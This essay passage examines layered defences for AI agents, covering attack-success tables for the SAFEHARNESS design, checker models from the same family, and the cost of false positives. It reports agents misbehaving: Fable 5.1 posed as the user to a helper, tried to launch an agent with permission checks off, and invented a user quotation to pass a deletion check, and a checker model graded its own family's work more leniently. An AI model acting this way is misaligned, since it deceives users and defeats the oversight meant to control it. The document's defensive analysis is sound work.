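*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares designs with different amounts of protection. The design it proposes has four linked layers. One cleans incoming text, another judges proposed actions, a third restricts tools, and the last saves states so that the software can restore them later. An alarm in one layer tightens the others. For example, if the text filter finds something suspicious, the next action gets a stricter check. If the action check confirms an attack, the software restores an earlier state and takes away the riskiest tools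 until the agent has behaved safely for a while.

The researchers used 200 tasks from an existing safety benchmark and five kinds of attack, including planted instructions, altered tool descriptions and false memories. These are the results for an ordinary agent loop with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in its non-reasoning mode:

| Protection | Attack success rate | Tasks with a meaningful response | Actions blocked |
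|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 95.3% | 0 |
| Safety policy in the standing instructions | 38.7% | 94.7% | 0 |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 45.0% | 95.0% | 88 |
| Pattern detector and a model that audits reasoning | 44.8% | 94.7% | 168 |
| Four linked layers | 26.4% | 94.3% | 1,152 |

The filter on inputs and outputs removed less than a tenth of the successful attacks, and a written safety policy removed more. The four linked layers removed nearly half. That is a real improvement, but far less than four independent layers with low failure rates would achieve. Four independent layers would produce the same result if each let through about 86% of the attacks that reached it.

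The comparison tested whole designs, so it does not show how much each layer or the links between them contributed. The tools were also simulated. GPT-4o-mini both judged actions inside the defence and graded the results. If it wrongly judged a harmful action safe, it could repeat the mistake when grading, which would make the defence look better than it was. Lin and colleagues also checked the grades with fixed rules, but they accept that models acting as judges may share blind spots.

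The tests of FIDES and *SecureClaw*'s reruns of CaMeL come closer to removing one layer at a time. Without its policy checks, each design let through attacks that the full version stopped, and CaMeL failed against almost every attack in one category. A system can therefore lose nearly all its protection against some attacks even when most of its parts remain.

A layer can also add almost no protection. In 2025, Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each test environment against its browser agent. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the existing safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set.

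### Can a model check its own family?

Auto mode uses a Claude model to check a Claude agent, and Auto-review uses a second Codex agent to check the first. Models from the same developer have similar training, so they may misread a situation in the same way. A checker may also favour work from its own model family. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model to do so since Opus 4.7.

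The effect was slight, and a developer can reduce it by not telling the checking model who produced the work. Checks by a model from the same family also catch serious problems. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a helper agent refused to post a code review because the user had not asked for it directly. Fable 5.1 then started another helper and wrote to it posing as the user. Auto mode blocked the command. It also stopped Fable 5.1 from launching an agent with permission checks turned off. These cases show that a Claude model does not simply approve whatever another Claude model does, but not how often it misses something.

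Using a checker from another company should remove some shared weaknesses, but not all of them, because an attack developed on one company's model can also work on another's. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks on a Claude model, and they still succeeded in 19% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode.

A deterministic control is less likely to share the agent's failures, provided it doesn't rely on the agent for its information. In another of Anthropic's cases, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 passed it by making up a quotation from the user. The check worked as designed, but it relied on the agent's account, so the agent's dishonesty defeated the check too. The harness could have taken the approval directly from the user's screen.

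### False confidence

Good test results can persuade people that they have solved the problem. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", which is much more confident than the company's written warnings about auto mode. Willison had predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, and hopes to be wrong.

Confidence in the layers also affects how much access people give an agent. If better layers cut the chance of failure to a tenth and a company responds by giving the agent access to ten times as much data, the expected harm is unchanged and the worst case is ten times larger. The wider access may still be worth having, but the company has used the improvement to make the agent more useful rather than safer.

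Strengthening one layer can also lead people to weaken another. Anthropic observes that a tight boundary around an agent lets people relax their oversight, and it offers a container in which Claude Code can run without asking for approval. This can be sensible, because the boundary protects the user more reliably than approval prompts that nobody reads. But once the approvals are gone, the company can't multiply their failure rate by the boundary's to estimate how often both layers would fail.

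### The cost of another layer

False positives accumulate as layers do. If any layer can block an action, and the layers wrongly block harmless actions at independent rates f₁ to fₙ, the combined false positive rate is

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ).

Three checks that each block 1% of harmless actions together block about 3%. Over a task of 100 actions, the chance of at least one needless block rises from 63% with one check to 95% with three. Needless blocks waste time and give users a reason to turn the checks off.

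In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, a second agent reviewed each proposed action. Adding the four layers to this setup reduced the share of tasks with a meaningful response from 86.5% to 77.9%, but raised the share of attacked tasks that the agents completed safely from 48.1% to 59.4%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the job. It is easier to justify when a failed task would only lose a draft but a successful attack could permanently expose a customer list.

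Developers can reduce the overhead of layered checks by running those that need the least computation first. Lin and colleagues check the agent's permissions before anything else, so the software doesn't call a model to evaluate an action that the permissions already rule out. Developers can also replace a layer instead of adding one. Anthropic's auto mode replaces constant approval requests with an automated check, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more code changes than other users. Those users chose the mode, so they may have been more productive to begin with, but the automated check plausibly saves them time.
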